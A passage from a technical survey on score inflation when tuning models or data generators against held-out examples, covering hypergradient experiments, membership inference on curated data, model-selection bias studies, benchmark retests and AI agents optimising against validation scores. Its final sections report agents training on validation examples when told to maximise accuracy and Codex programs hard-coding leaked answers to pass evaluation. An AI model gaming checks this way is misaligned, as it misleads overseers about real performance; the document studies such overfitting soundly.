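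| Language model, perplexity | 1,691,951 | 68.18 | 66.14 |

In the image experiment, the 6,659 settings were the weights of a network that produced altered versions of the CIFAR-10 training images, so the network was effectively a generator. It was trained alongside the classifier, which had a warm start. Tuning raised accuracy by 2.6 points on the selection batch and by 2.0 points on the test set, so most of the improvement was real. The difference of 0.6 points is a rough estimate of the inflation, since the standard error of the test score alone is about 0.2 points.

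In the language-model results, perplexity was lower on the test set than on the selection batch in every row, even before tuning, so the test text was probably easier. Comparing the two columns would therefore show no sign of inflation, and the changes between rows are more informative. Tuning seven settings lowered perplexity by 6.50 on the selection batch and by 5.51 on the test set. Moving to 1.7 million settings lowered it by a further 1.04 on the selection batch but only 0.26 on the test set. About three quarters of the further gain on the selection batch was therefore specific to that batch, although random variation could account for some of it.

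A more accurate hypergradient didn't make the inflation worse. It raised the image classifier's scores on both the selection batch and the test set by half a point, from 94.6% and 94.1% with a cruder approximation. This agrees with *Understanding the Generalization of Bilevel Programming in Hyperparameter Optimization*, whose analysis suggests that better hypergradient estimates tend to improve performance on new data.

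The length of the search matters more. In the classification tests of *Fine-grained Analysis of Stability and Generalization for Stochastic Bilevel Optimization*, test error began to rise after about 3,000 outer steps with 32 inner steps each. Validation and test errors were also higher when the validation set had only 500 examples.

Overfitting also depends on the kind of feedback. Bao and colleagues compared hypergradients with random search, which tries random settings and keeps those with the lowest validation error. When the task was to learn how much weight to give each training example, random search showed no overfitting, however long it ran. But it also fitted the validation data less well than hypergradients did, and on a task with about 200,000 settings to tune, 10,000 tries brought no clear improvement. In a comparison with fewer settings, both methods fitted the validation data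 well, and the hypergradient method then overfitted much more and did worse on test data. Plain scores may therefore work better for a small generator, but hypergradients may be the only practical option for a very large one.

*Efficient hyperparameter optimization by way of PAC-Bayes bound minimization* argues that limiting access to held-out data can needlessly and severely harm a model's performance. It instead discourages overfitting by adding a penalty when the gradients on the training and validation data disagree. This is sensible when the two sets are independent real examples, because features on which they agree are unlikely to be due to chance. When the training data are generated, however, an outer loop can make the gradients agree by imitating the selection batch, including its chance features.

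### Patterns carried by readable text

Fifty million penalties on individual weights can control a network, which is unsurprising because they act on it directly. Readable text seems much less precise. The QR-code experiment of Thrush and colleagues tested how precisely such text can shape a model.

Each cell of the code corresponded to one of 441 weights in the output layer of GPT-2. The outer loop's loss was low if training raised the weights for cells of one colour and lowered those for cells of the other. The instructions given to the generator, a version of Llama 3.2, did not mention a pattern. In each of 200 rounds, the generator wrote 98,304 paraphrases, and GPT-2 trained on them for 96 steps, starting from its original weights. After GPT-2 trained on the finished generator's texts, a scanner could read the code in its weights.

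The pattern holds at most 441 bits, so there were more than 200 paraphrases for every bit, and each paraphrase needed to push the weights only very slightly in the right direction. For comparison, the yes-or-no labels of a 500-example selection batch hold at most 500 bits.

Thrush and colleagues ran this experiment only once because of its cost, and they didn't check the generator on unseen articles during training. They studied the method more closely with a smaller target, a 42-pixel picture of the number 67, and this time tested the generator on unseen articles. Its paraphrases still looked normal. When the reward calculation covered all 96 training steps, one run came close to the full picture and a second reproduced every pixel. Calculations that covered only one or eight steps never gave a perfect picture, although the generator produced the same total number of texts.

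The choice of optimiser made an even larger difference. Thrush and colleagues tried up to 14 learning rates for plain gradient descent in the reward calculation, but none came close to matching Adam. In a separate test, training the final learner with Adam on texts from a generator tuned with plain gradient descent didn't help. Adam rescales the step for each weight, which the full hypergradient takes into account but a simple comparison of two gradients does not. A reward that ignores the optimiser can therefore miss much of the control a generator could have over a learner.

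The experiment with the 32-character identifier came closer to leakage, because the selection batch was in effect a single item. Once the generator wrote out the identifier, the training data contained a copy of the held-out item. A search for copied text would find the identifier but nothing suspicious in the paraphrases that carried the QR code.

These experiments show that an outer loop can use readable text to pass a few hundred arbitrary bits into a model, even one with a fresh set of weights. However, their objective rewarded only the chosen target. An outer loop that minimises the average error over thousands of real examples has less to gain from storing details of any one of them.

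### Detecting who was in a private target set

Some organisations want a model that works well on sensitive records, such as medical scans, but don't want to train on them. They can use the records to choose public data and train only on that data. In *Curation Leaks*, Wahdany, Jagielski and colleagues (2026) tested whether this keeps the records private. The private records, called the target set, have the same role as a selection batch.

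Wahdany and colleagues used membership inference, which tries to determine whether a particular example was in the target set. The attacker knows the public data, the selection method and a list of candidates for the target set, but not which candidates were in it. They report the share of true members detected when the attack wrongly flags 1% of non-members. Random guessing would detect 1% of members.

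One study examined two ways to select from a public pool of 12.8 million captioned images. Nearest-neighbour selection scores each public image by its similarity to the most similar target image. TRAK, a gradient-based method, estimates how much each public image would help a model on the target images, on average.

Attackers who could see the scores detected 98.4% of the members of a target set of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images under nearest-neighbour selection and 100% under TRAK. Larger target sets made TRAK safer because each image had less influence on the average, but sets of fewer than 5,000 images remained highly exposed. Under nearest-neighbour selection, an attacker who saw only which public images had been chosen could still identify every target image that had influenced the choice.

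Attacking the final model was harder. Many target images had no influence on the scores because they were not the nearest neighbour of any public image. This was true of 98% of target images in one medical dataset. The attacker therefore added a few altered images to the public pool before selection. The selection method would tend to choose one of these only if a particular private image was in the target set, and training on the altered image would leave a recognisable trace in the model.

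With nearest-neighbour selection, this attack detected up to 21.4% of members, a rate reached with a target set of 100 satellite images. It had some success at every target-set size. With TRAK, small target sets leaked even more, but detection fell steeply as the sets grew. Wahdany and colleagues first confirmed that five planted examples left a detectable trace in models trained on as many as a million images. To save computation, they then recorded only whether the selection included the planted examples, without training a model each time. The rates therefore assume that an attacker always reads the trace correctly.

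Adding noise to the selection scores, in the manner of differential privacy, greatly reduced detection. A smaller ε means more noise.

| Privacy setting | Nearest neighbour | TRAK |
|---|---|---|
| No noise | 98.4% | 100% |
| ε = 1,000 | 85.9% | 100% |
| ε = 100 | 5.4% | 33.2% |
| ε = 10 | 1.1% | 1.7% |

These figures cover only attacks on the scores, and Wahdany and colleagues leave the effect on the quality of the selected data largely to future work. The noise that defeats this attack is also far too weak to guarantee a reliable held-out score. Dwork and colleagues' guarantee limits the optimism gap to about ε, which is useful when ε is a few hundredths but guarantees nothing at ε = 10.

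A simpler change worked almost as well for similarity-based selection. Comparing each public image with the average of the target images, instead of the nearest target image, lowered detection to 1.6% without any noise. Removing the most exposed 5% of target images raised detection, because other images then became the nearest neighbours.

Most of this should carry over to generated data. A team might generate a large pool of candidates and keep those most similar to real examples, which is nearest-neighbour selection. Fan and colleagues reward question-and-answer pairs using scores that, like TRAK's, are computed by comparing gradients on candidate data with gradients on real examples. A generator that adapts to its rewards could pass on even more information, because it isn't limited to a fixed pool.

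The 21.4% figure applies less well to ordinary research projects, because nobody plants examples in them. Membership inference also doesn't measure score inflation, and *Curation Leaks* does not compare accuracy on target images with accuracy on new ones. The paper does show that single held-out examples can noticeably affect which training data are chosen. The usual argument for an unbiased score requires that they have no such effect.

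### What retraining from scratch removes

Information about a selection batch can reach the learner through the final version of the data or through the learner's own weights, which keep traces of earlier training data. Training a new learner on the final data prevents information from passing through the weights. In the one-image MNIST experiment, this reduced accuracy from 90.8% to 12.9% because nearly all the information had reached the original learner through its weights.

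Held-out information can still reach a model through the generated data when the model's weights are reset. In the QR-code experiment, GPT-2 restarted from its original weights in every round, and the pattern still reached the trained model. Cold-started classifiers reached 89.1% accuracy on MNIST with ten artificial images. In another cold-start experiment, Vicol and colleagues adjusted the heights of 13 artificial points so that a curve fitted to them would pass through one real point. Different approximations of the hypergradient produced different sets of points. All of them fitted the real point, so the error on the selection batch gave no basis for choosing between them, although they would have led to different predictions elsewhere.

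The amount of information that can take this second route depends on how much of the final data the outer loop can adjust. One MNIST image and its label consist of 794 numbers, and a cold-started classifier trained on them reached only 30.7% accuracy. Ten images and their labels consist of 7,940 numbers. The outer loop can adjust far more when a language model writes 98,304 paraphrases.

A team that plans to publish its generated data should train a new learner on them, since other people will not have the original weights. If accuracy collapses, the dataset doesn't contain what the team thought it did. Even if accuracy stays high, the score on the selection batch may be too high, because that batch helped to shape the new learner's training data.

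When the outer loop tunes many settings, Lorraine and colleagues recommend using a large share of the real data for validation, then fixing the tuned settings and retraining from scratch on all the real data. This gave the best results in their tests with a simple digit classifier. It makes good use of scarce examples, but it also trains the model directly on the validation examples, so the team needs a separate test set to measure how well the model works.

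## Studies of model selection and retests of old benchmarks

People have chosen models and settings by their held-out scores for decades, and several researchers have measured how much this inflated the winning scores. On datasets with a few hundred examples, careless selection can produce a bigger apparent gain than switching to a different learning algorithm. The inflation is hard to detect on some of the most heavily reused benchmarks.

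### Tuning on the examples used for scoring

Cawley and Talbot (2010), in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, measured the effect of a common shortcut. A researcher tunes a model's settings once on all the available data, often in a preliminary study, then fixes them and estimates the error by ten-fold cross-validation. Ten-fold cross-validation splits the data into ten parts, trains a model on nine, tests it on the tenth, and repeats until each part has been used once for testing. No model trains on its own test examples, but those examples were already used to choose the settings.

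Cawley and Talbot compared the shortcut with a strict version that retuned the settings in each fold, using only the nine training parts. They tested kernel ridge regression, a classifier with just two settings to tune, on 13 standard datasets with 140 to 1,300 training examples each. The shortcut gave a lower error on all 13, by between 0.02 and 1.19 percentage points. The difference was more than twice its standard error on 11 of them.

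| Dataset | Error, tuned once on all data | Error, tuned afresh in each fold | Inflation (points) | Spread between three algorithms (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 26.28% | 27.47% | 1.19 | 0.22 |
| Thyroid | 3.74% | 4.28% | 0.54 | 0.45 |
| Titanic | 22.17% | 22.49% | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Twonorm (artificial) | 2.48% | 2.50% | 0.02 | 0.21 |

The last column gives the range of error rates across three classifiers that Cawley and Talbot tuned strictly. On seven of the 13 datasets, the inflation was larger than that range. Researchers who tuned their own method with the shortcut and the baselines strictly could therefore report an improvement that didn't exist.

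A comparison can be unfair even when every method uses the same shortcut. Cawley and Talbot showed this with another protocol, then in wide use, which tunes settings on the first five of 100 train-test splits and applies the median settings to all 100. On five of the 13 datasets, it inflated the measured performance of kernel ridge regression significantly more than that of a rival classifier. In a further test, it improved results most when the selection score was noisiest, which hid the weakness of the least reliable way of choosing settings. Comparisons on a shared selection batch are probably unfair in the same way, since a flexible generator can gain more from the batch than a simple baseline can.

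### Nested cross-validation

The remedy is to treat tuning as part of training and to repeat it every time a model is tested. With 500 examples and five folds, nested cross-validation works as follows:

1. Split the examples into five folds of 100.
2. Set one fold aside and choose the settings by cross-validation on the other 400 examples.
3. Train a model on those 400 with the chosen settings.
4. Score it once on the fold that was set aside.
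5. Do the same for the other four folds and average the five scores.
6. Tune and train once more on all 500 examples to get the model for actual use.

The average estimates how well the whole procedure works with 400 examples. It usually slightly underestimates the performance of the final model, which is trained on 500.

To test a data generator this way, the team sets aside 100 examples in each fold, starts with an untuned generator and uses the other 400 examples as the selection batch. It runs the complete outer loop, generates a dataset, trains a new learner on it and scores that learner on the 100 examples. If the learner trains only on generated data, step 2 needs no inner cross-validation, because the learner never trains on any of the 400 examples. The team may still want to reserve some of them as a tuning set.

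This uses scarce data better than a fixed split of 200 examples for steering, 100 for tuning and 200 for testing. The outer loop has 300 examples for steering after the team sets aside 100 for tuning, and all 500 count toward the final score. The standard error at 80% accuracy is then about 1.8 points instead of 2.8, though this is approximate because the five learners share most of their real data.

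Five folds and a final run require more computation, since they take six complete outer loops instead of one. A 120-round run like that of Thrush and colleagues would grow to 720 rounds, each with its own training run.

The folds also prevent leakage only from steps carried out inside them. If somebody wrote the generator's prompts after reading all 500 examples, every fold leaks, just as in a preliminary study. If the team changes the method because of a disappointing nested score and tries again, it has used the nested score for selection too.

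### How often tuning goes too far

Besides inflating the validation score, a search can make the model itself worse by abandoning good settings for worse ones that got lucky on the validation data. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (Schneider, Bischl and Feurer, 2025) calls this overtuning. At any point in a search, the current choice is the candidate with the lowest validation error so far. Overtuning is the true error of the final choice minus the lowest true error of any choice along the way. Dividing it by the largest improvement in true error over the starting settings gives relative overtuning. If the true error starts at 20%, falls to 15% and ends at 16%, the search has lost one of the five points it had gained, a relative overtuning of 0.2. A value above 1 means that the tuned model is worse than the untuned one.

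Schneider and colleagues reanalysed the published records of seven large tuning studies. About 60% of runs showed no overtuning and about 70% had an overtuning value below 0.1, but about 10% ended up worse than they had started. These shares exclude the 38.5% of runs in which tuning had improved test performance by less than 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1. One study showed almost no overtuning, while in two others it affected more than half of the runs and was severe in over 15%.

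One of the seven studies systematically varied the size of the data, which allows an estimate of the optimism gap. It covered 14,400 random searches of 500 candidates each, and Schneider and colleagues fitted a statistical model to the results. For datasets of 500 examples, with 100 used for validation, the gap in accuracy in this model was about 3.0 points for a simple linear classifier and about 5.1 points for CatBoost, a more flexible method based on decision trees. Retraining the chosen models on all 500 examples before the test probably made the measured gap slightly smaller. If 500 candidates all had an accuracy of 80% and made their mistakes independently, picking the best on 100 examples would give a gap of about 12 points, much larger than the gaps estimated for real candidates. Having 5,000 examples instead of 500 reduced the gap by 2.6 points, and five rounds of five-fold cross-validation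 reduced it by 2.8.

A bigger gap doesn't always mean a worse choice of model. Some of the searches drew a new random validation split for each candidate. Among searches that used one split at a time and scored candidates by ROC AUC, a measure of how well a classifier ranks examples, redrawing the split raised the gap by 5.5 points but brought the chosen models 0.6 points closer to the best candidate available.

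A search that learns from earlier scores is closer to an outer loop than a random search is. Schneider and colleagues found that one such method, Bayesian optimisation, overtuned slightly more often than random search but less severely. The evidence on longer searches conflicts. They cite a 2019 study by Fabris and Freitas, which found no significant link between the number of steps and the optimism gap on 17 datasets, and a 2025 study by Schröder and colleagues of 64 datasets, which separated two causes of inflated scores: picking the winner and the optimiser adapting to the validation scores. Larger validation sets reduced the inflation from picking the winner, but the inflation from adaptation could persist, and it grew with the number of steps.

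### New images for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

For about ten years, researchers compared image classifiers on the same CIFAR-10 and ImageNet images. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built new test sets by repeating the original collection procedures as closely as they could. They took 2,000 new CIFAR-10 images from the larger collection that the original images came from, and 10,000 new ImageNet images from the photo site Flickr. Paid workers checked the ImageNet labels under the original instructions. The researchers tested a wide range of published models on the new sets.

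| Benchmark and model | Original images | New images | Rank, original → new |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, best model | 98.4% | 95.5% | 1 → 1 |
| CIFAR-10, a wide residual network | 95.9% | 89.7% | 16 → 14 |
| CIFAR-10, random features | 85.6% | 73.1% | 31 → 31 |
| ImageNet, best model | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 → 3 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 → 21 |
| ImageNet, AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 → 64 |

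Every model was less accurate on the new images, by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet, but the models' ranking hardly changed. Recht and colleagues split each drop into inflation from reusing the old images, a difference in difficulty between the old and new images, and sampling error, which accounts for only about a point.

Each extra point of accuracy on the original images went with about 1.7 extra points on the new CIFAR-10 images and 1.1 on the new ImageNet ones. If reuse were the main cause of the lower accuracy on the new images, gains on the original images should have shrunk on the new ones, because the designers of later models had longer to adapt to the original images.

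The difficulty of the test images had a large effect on accuracy. Recht and colleagues recorded how many workers matched each ImageNet picture to its label. They built their main test set to have the same distribution of these counts as the original, and average accuracy was 11.8 points lower than on the original images. When they kept only the pictures that workers matched most often, average accuracy was 2.1 points higher than on the original. Both test sets were used on the same models, and all the pictures had correct labels.

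Scores near 100% are squeezed together, and harder images spread them out again, so the slopes above 1 don't mean that later models had adapted less than earlier ones. Recht and colleagues also used a probit scale, which corrects for the squeezing by converting each accuracy into standard deviations of a normal curve. On that scale, the best CIFAR-10 model leads the random-features model by about 1.1 on both sets of images.

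The results also don't show that the old scores were accurate. Recht and colleagues acknowledge that the ranking and the slope would be the same if reuse had inflated every model's score by the same few points. The retest is good evidence that a reused test set can still separate better models from worse ones, but much weaker evidence of how accurate any one model would be on new examples.

### Public and private scores on Kaggle

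Kaggle contests usually compute the public score and the final, private score on random parts of one test set, so the two parts should be about equally difficult. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) compared the two scores in 120 contests with at least 1,000 submissions each.

They looked most closely at the 34 contests scored by accuracy. In 29 of them, the average difference between public and private accuracy was within about 2 points and was about as likely to be negative as positive. The top tenth of submissions showed more signs of overfitting, but the effect was typically below 1 point. In a contest to predict which insurance policies customers would buy, the top submissions' public scores were about 1 point too high. In a speech-recognition contest with 24,263 submissions and only 3,171 public examples, the top submissions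 did slightly better on the private part. In the worst case, that many exact scores would be more than enough to overfit the public part completely, but the submissions were spread across many teams.

The other five contests had larger differences. One had a split that wasn't random, one drew all its data from seven people, and three had a public or private part with between 90 and 209 examples. Roelofs and colleagues treat these contests as outliers and suggest using at least 10,000 test examples to protect against overfitting. A team with 500 real examples is closer to the outliers than to the typical contest. Adaptation may not have caused the outliers' larger differences, though, because the differences were smaller among the very best submissions, which suggests noise or a faulty split.

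### Why the overfitting was mild

*Similar mistakes.* Mania and colleagues compared 66 ImageNet models in pairs. On average, two models were both right or both wrong on 85% of the images, against 62% if their mistakes had been independent. All 66 models were right on 27.8% of the images, and all were wrong on 4.7%. For twenty networks from an automated search, the average pairwise agreement on CIFAR-10 was 97.5%, against about 94% if their mistakes had been independent. By the earlier √(1 − ρ) rule, agreement at either level reduces the gap from picking the best model by a little over a third. That is too small a reduction to explain most of the difference between the worst case and the Kaggle results.

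Learners trained on data from one generator probably agree at least as much, so a team that picks the best of several thousand datasets should get the same protection. The protection is doubtful with hypergradients, because even if each learner is almost identical to the one before it, thousands of small changes add up when every one is made to lower the error on the selection batch.

Feldman and colleagues showed that having more classes makes a test set harder to overfit using accuracy scores, and *Optimal multiclass overfitting by sequence reconstruction from Hamming queries* (2019) later worked out how much overfitting is possible for any number of classes. The number of classes can't be the main reason benchmark rankings held up, though, because CIFAR-10 has only ten classes and its ranking held up as well as ImageNet's. Schneider and colleagues did find more overtuning on two-class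 tasks than on tasks with more classes, but the two kinds of task were also scored with different performance measures.

The argument should still hold for a generator tuned by thousands of accuracy scores, because each score reveals little about any one label. It doesn't hold for hypergradients. Under the usual classification loss, the derivative with respect to a model's output for a class is p − 1 if that class is correct and p otherwise, where p is the probability the model gives that class. The only negative derivative therefore identifies the correct label, whether there are two classes or 1,000. Averaging over a batch obscures this information, but the limits for accuracy scores still don't apply.

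*Limited memory.* Zrnic and Hardt (2019), in *Natural Analysts in Adaptive Data Analysis*, suggest that real analysts are less dangerous than the worst case because they forget. In their model, an analyst has a state of mind that changes after every answer, and each change shrinks the influence of the previous state by a factor λ below 1. They prove that t adaptive queries can then have answers with an error of at most the order of

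√(K · d · ln t / n), where K = ln(1/(1 − λ)) / ln(1/λ)

and d is the number of values in each answer, ignoring smaller logarithmic factors. For λ = 0.9, K is about 22, however long the search lasts. For λ = 0.99 it is about 460. A similar result covers analysts who react less and less to new answers. The theorems assume a suitable mechanism for answering, typically one that adds noise, so they don't directly cover a public ranking with exact scores. The retests can't confirm the explanation either, since they don't record how researchers used earlier results.

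Zrnic and Hardt argue that their definitions also cover gradient descent in various settings, which would help to explain why it overfits less than its adaptive nature suggests. Under plain gradient descent, a generator's parameters are their starting values plus the sum of all the steps so far, so the effect of early answers doesn't fade and λ is 1. A learning rate that shrinks by a constant factor every round would fit the second definition, because later answers then have less and less effect. But the error limit under this definition grows with the fourth root of d, which here is the number of adjustable parameters. The limit may be useful with five parameters, but with a million it is uninformative until there are, very roughly, several thousand real examples, and lowering it to 0.1 takes a hundred times as many. A warm-started learner also retains the effects of earlier rounds, as the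 one-image MNIST experiment showed.

*Short descriptions.* Arora and Zhang proposed in 2021 that successful models overfit little because their recipes are short. Bertran and colleagues explain that the relevant length is that of the shortest description from which a capable colleague could rebuild the model without having seen any held-out results. If that description fits in 200 bits, the counting theorem limits the gap, at 95% confidence, to 3.8 points for 50,000 test examples and 38 points for 500. Short recipes could therefore explain much of ImageNet's durability, but they give little assurance about a small selection batch. Tests with AI agents support the idea that good recipes are short.

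A generator with five settings has a short description, and one steered by a written prompt may have one too. Millions of weights adjusted by hypergradients have no obvious short description, but their useful effect might. If an untuned generator given the instruction "paraphrase this in simple Spanish" produced equally good training data, those five words would describe the real benefit of tuning. A team could test this by writing such an instruction, generating new data with it, and comparing a learner trained on that data with one trained on the tuned generator's data, using fresh examples. If the learner trained on the new data does just as well, the instruction captures everything useful in the tuned weights.

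The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* adds that researchers tend to publish only clear improvements, so a benchmark works somewhat like the Ladder. It says this habit and model similarity probably don't explain everything. An outer loop that updates its generator after every score or gradient does not filter out small improvements in this way.

### From benchmarks to optimised generators

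The case for expecting an optimised generator to overfit only mildly depends on the held-out batch being large. Overfitting was mild in Kaggle contests with up to 35,000 submitted models each, and most tuning runs in the records of Schneider and colleagues showed no overtuning. Hypergradients do not necessarily make overfitting severe. They inflated the score by only about 0.6 points in the larger image experiment of Lorraine and colleagues. A team with tens of thousands of real examples and a fairly simple generator can reasonably hope for similarly mild overfitting.

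The evidence that tuning on held-out data can raise test error comes from small datasets, and Cawley and Talbot give the clearest example. They compared kernel ridge regression that uses one scale for all input features with a more flexible version that has a separate scale for each. The flexible version can do everything the simple one can, so with ideal settings it is at least as accurate. Cawley and Talbot tuned both versions by numerically minimising cross-validation error. On most of the 13 datasets, the flexible version reached a lower cross-validation error but a higher test error. Its test error was significantly lower on only one dataset, the one with the most training examples.

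The heart-disease dataset, with 170 training examples, had one of the worst results. The flexible version had 14 settings to tune instead of two. Its cross-validation error, a sum of squares, fell from 42.6 to 37.0, but its test error rose from 16.7% to 22.8%. In another experiment, on artificial data with 64 training examples, the average test error began to rise after 30 to 40 steps of tuning, while the cross-validation error was still falling.

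Fourteen settings are very few for a data generator. ImageNet researchers and Kaggle contestants mostly received single scores, usually on thousands of examples shared by many separate groups. A generator tuned by hypergradients on 500 examples gets far more detailed feedback from far less data, and all of that feedback goes into one system. The heart-disease result is therefore a closer precedent for such a generator than ImageNet is.

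## Experiments with AI agents that search against a held-out score

Researchers now hand some of this tuning to AI agents, which are language models that can edit files and run programs. An agent changes a training script, trains a model, reads the model's score on held-out examples, keeps or undoes the change, and tries again, up to several hundred times without supervision. Agents also allow experiments that nobody could run on human researchers, who can't forget a score they have seen. An experimenter can start a fresh agent that has never seen a score and control exactly what feedback it gets.

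Agents built their own training data in only one of the five studies discussed here, *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026). In the other four, they changed training code, model settings or other software, so those results apply to generated data only by analogy.

### Searching with hidden validation examples

Bertran and colleagues gave agents running on the language model Claude Opus a starter script for each of eight tasks, which ranged from predicting incomes from census records to training a small language model. The agents had the training data in their workspace but not the validation examples. They could submit a model and get back only its validation score. The validation set was therefore a selection batch, and a holdout set of the same size served as the test set. In most tasks, each set had 5,000 to 50,000 examples. Validation and holdout scores stayed close throughout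 the search on all eight tasks.

The experiment also tested directly whether good training recipes are short. Each time an agent set a new best score, a second agent read the log of the search and summarised the winning strategy in at most 32 tokens (words or pieces of words). A fresh agent then used the summary and the training data to train its own model, without any validation examples or scores. A 64-token summary for a language model begins "12L 768 6h128", meaning 12 layers, a width of 768 and six attention heads of size 128.

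The fresh agent's model matched the original agent's at 38 of 41 checkpoints, the points at which the search reached a new best score. Two of the misses were on ImageNet and one was on CIFAR-10. Doubling the summaries to 64 tokens also gave 38 matches. On the six tasks where Bertran and colleagues tried an empty summary, the fresh agents' models did only about as well as the original agent's first model, so the summaries supplied the useful part of the search.

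The standard for a match is lenient, however. The fresh agent's model could score up to 5% worse in relative terms, or 4.7 points at 94% accuracy, and still match, so an optimism gap of two or three points could go unnoticed. The counting theorem also gives only a loose bound. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a 32-token summary, it limits the gap at 95% confidence to about 20 points for 5,000 validation examples and 6 points for 50,000, and this limit applies to the fresh agent's model, not the original. Comparing validation and holdout scores directly gives better evidence that these searches overfitted little.

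Bertran and colleagues repeated the searches with the one-bit Ladder, which revealed only whether a new model had beaten the best so far. With three runs per condition, these agents' holdout scores matched or slightly exceeded those of agents that saw exact scores on all eight tasks. On the five classification tasks, the final validation and holdout scores differed by 0.0 to 1.9 points, well inside the Ladder's 95% intervals. The agents were mostly choosing between strategies with clearly different results, so they had little need for exact scores.

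### A reproduction test for overfitting

In a stress test, Bertran and colleagues tried to make the agents overfit. The agents could now open the validation examples and labels, and were told that their only objective was to maximise validation accuracy. Some tasks also had far fewer validation examples. The CIFAR-10 task had only 200, and a tenth of its training and validation labels were wrong.

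At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation score was more than 10% better than the holdout score in relative terms, because the agents had trained models on the validation examples. They added these examples to the training data on the census task, fine-tuned the model on them on CIFAR-10, and switched to training on validation text alone on the language-modelling task. This is leakage by copying, so the stress test does not measure how much selection alone would have inflated the scores.

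The reproduction test works as follows:

1. An agent summarises the strategy behind a checkpoint in at most 128 tokens.
2. A fresh agent without the validation data follows the summary and trains a model.
3. The experimenters score that model on the validation set and flag the checkpoint if the original scored more than 5% better.

A summary can include the advice to train on validation examples, but the fresh agent has none, so an advantage that depends on those examples should disappear.

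The test flagged all 38 overfitted checkpoints and 6 of the other 64, a false-alarm rate of 9%. Of its 44 flags, 86% were correct, but overfitting was very common in this experiment. If only 5% of checkpoints in ordinary research were overfitted and the error rates stayed the same, about a third of the flags would be correct. A checkpoint can also fail because the summary left out an important detail, as happened with the three misses in the ordinary runs. A flag is a good reason to score the model on new examples, but it doesn't prove overfitting.

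For generated data, the fresh agent would have to write a new dataset from the summary, as in the earlier suggestion to replace a tuned generator with a short instruction. False alarms would probably be more common, because a 128-token summary may not capture what makes several thousand well-chosen exercises useful, even when their benefit is real.

The summaries and the Ladder also assume that the language model did not memorise the validation examples during its own training. Bertran and colleagues banned pretrained models on ImageNet for a related reason, but they acknowledge that only datasets newer than the agent would address the concern more directly.

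### Many false steps and a small final gap

While the Ladder experiment compared final models, Sun and colleagues examined every accepted change in a trial of REUSE, their method for accepting only real improvements. The task was to predict whether a patch of forest in Covertype, a public dataset, belonged to the most common cover type in the set. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small language model from 2024, proposed up to eight changes per round for 200 rounds. It could change the type of classifier, the input features and various settings, but not the 50,000 training examples.

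Each acceptance rule had 30 runs with an evaluation set of 2,000 examples and 30 with 10,000. A separate set of 50,000 examples, which no rule could access, gave an estimate of each accepted change's true effect. A step counts as false if that estimate was zero or negative. The gains and gaps in the table are in percentage points of accuracy, averaged over the runs.

| Acceptance rule | Evaluation examples | False steps | True final gain | Optimism gap |
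|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest measured gain | 2,000 | 75 of 390 | 7.04 | 0.43 |
| Elite | 2,000 | 89 of 429 | 6.72 | 0.47 |
| PACE-style | 2,000 | 4 of 193 | 6.45 | 0.31 |
| Bonferroni-style | 2,000 | 0 of 38 | 2.35 | 0.21 |
| REUSE | 2,000 | 0 of 97 | 7.02 | 0.05 |
| Largest measured gain | 10,000 | 71 of 426 | 7.19 | 0.15 |
| Elite | 10,000 | 59 of 410 | 6.85 | 0.16 |
| PACE-style | 10,000 | 3 of 243 | 7.23 | 0.10 |
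| Bonferroni-style | 10,000 | 0 of 194 | 6.90 | 0.10 |
| REUSE | 10,000 | 0 of 177 | 7.19 | 0.06 |

Elite also accepts the largest measured gain, but it edits one of the four best systems found so far instead of always editing the current one. With 2,000 examples, 20.7% of the changes it accepted were false steps, yet the measured improvement of its final system was only about half a point too high.

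These two results are compatible because the errors at each step add up to the final gap:

optimism gap = sum over accepted changes of (measured gain − true gain).

Elite accepted about 14 changes per run, so it overstated the effect of each by only 0.03 points on average. It accepted a change for even one extra correct answer among 2,000, which raises accuracy by 0.05 points. A change that makes the system 0.1 points worse and alters the result on about 40 of the 2,000 examples will still look like an improvement about one time in three. A search that considers up to 1,600 changes will find many of these, but each does little damage. Elite's worst accepted change lowered accuracy by 1.1 points, while its searches gained 6.7 points on average.

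The PACE-style rule tests each change at the 5% significance level and does not correct for the number of tests. Even so, it removed nearly all the false steps. The Bonferroni-style rule divides the 5% by the 1,600 possible comparisons, so a change needs a p-value below about 0.00003. It accepted no false steps, but with 2,000 examples it also rejected most of the real improvements. REUSE starts out much less strict than the Bonferroni-style rule. When it tests a single candidate, the first test requires a p-value of at most 0.00625.

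The Bonferroni-style rule, which has no correction for adaptive choice, also accepted no false steps, so the trial doesn't show that REUSE's correction was necessary. With 10,000 examples, the rule's final gain was 0.29 points below REUSE's, with a standard error of 0.17.

Unlike the other rules, REUSE first screened changes on 20,000 development examples and submitted only those that passed. In ten further runs with 2,000 evaluation examples, this led to about four tests per run on the evaluation set. Sun and colleagues also tried a version that tested one candidate on the evaluation set in every round. It accepted no false steps, but it accepted only 1.0 changes per run with 2,000 examples and 3.3 with 10,000, fewer than the Bonferroni-style rule did. Much of REUSE's final gain therefore probably came from the screening.

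In a further experiment, the screening was weaker because it used only 500 development examples. REUSE rejected all nine harmful or useless changes that reached its test. Without the test, six such changes were accepted in ten runs, but the final accuracy was not significantly different. A team that only wants a good final model may therefore need an untouched test set more than a strict acceptance rule. The strict rule is more useful to a team that wants to claim that each change helped.

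### Feedback that contains the answers

Agents can overfit much faster if the feedback includes the correct answers. In *Autoresearch with Coding Agents*, Askarbekuly, Al Mdfaa and colleagues (2026) describe an accident of this kind. They asked agents to write a program that identifies the Quran verses in a speech-recognition transcript and divides the transcript by verse. The agents wrote ordinary code and did not train a model. The score is the sum of three error rates, so lower is better, and a program that never gives an answer scores 2.0. Two agents, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, had three runs each, with a limit of one hour or 30 experiments.

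In the first study, the agents optimised their programs on the same 258 recordings that produced the final score. When a program made a mistake, the failure report printed the correct verse numbers. Claude Code reached scores of 0.062 to 0.088 and Codex reached 0.005 to 0.010. But the Codex programs contained between 19 and 41 hard-coded verse numbers, while the Claude Code programs contained none. One Codex program recognised a particular garbled transcript and returned its verse.

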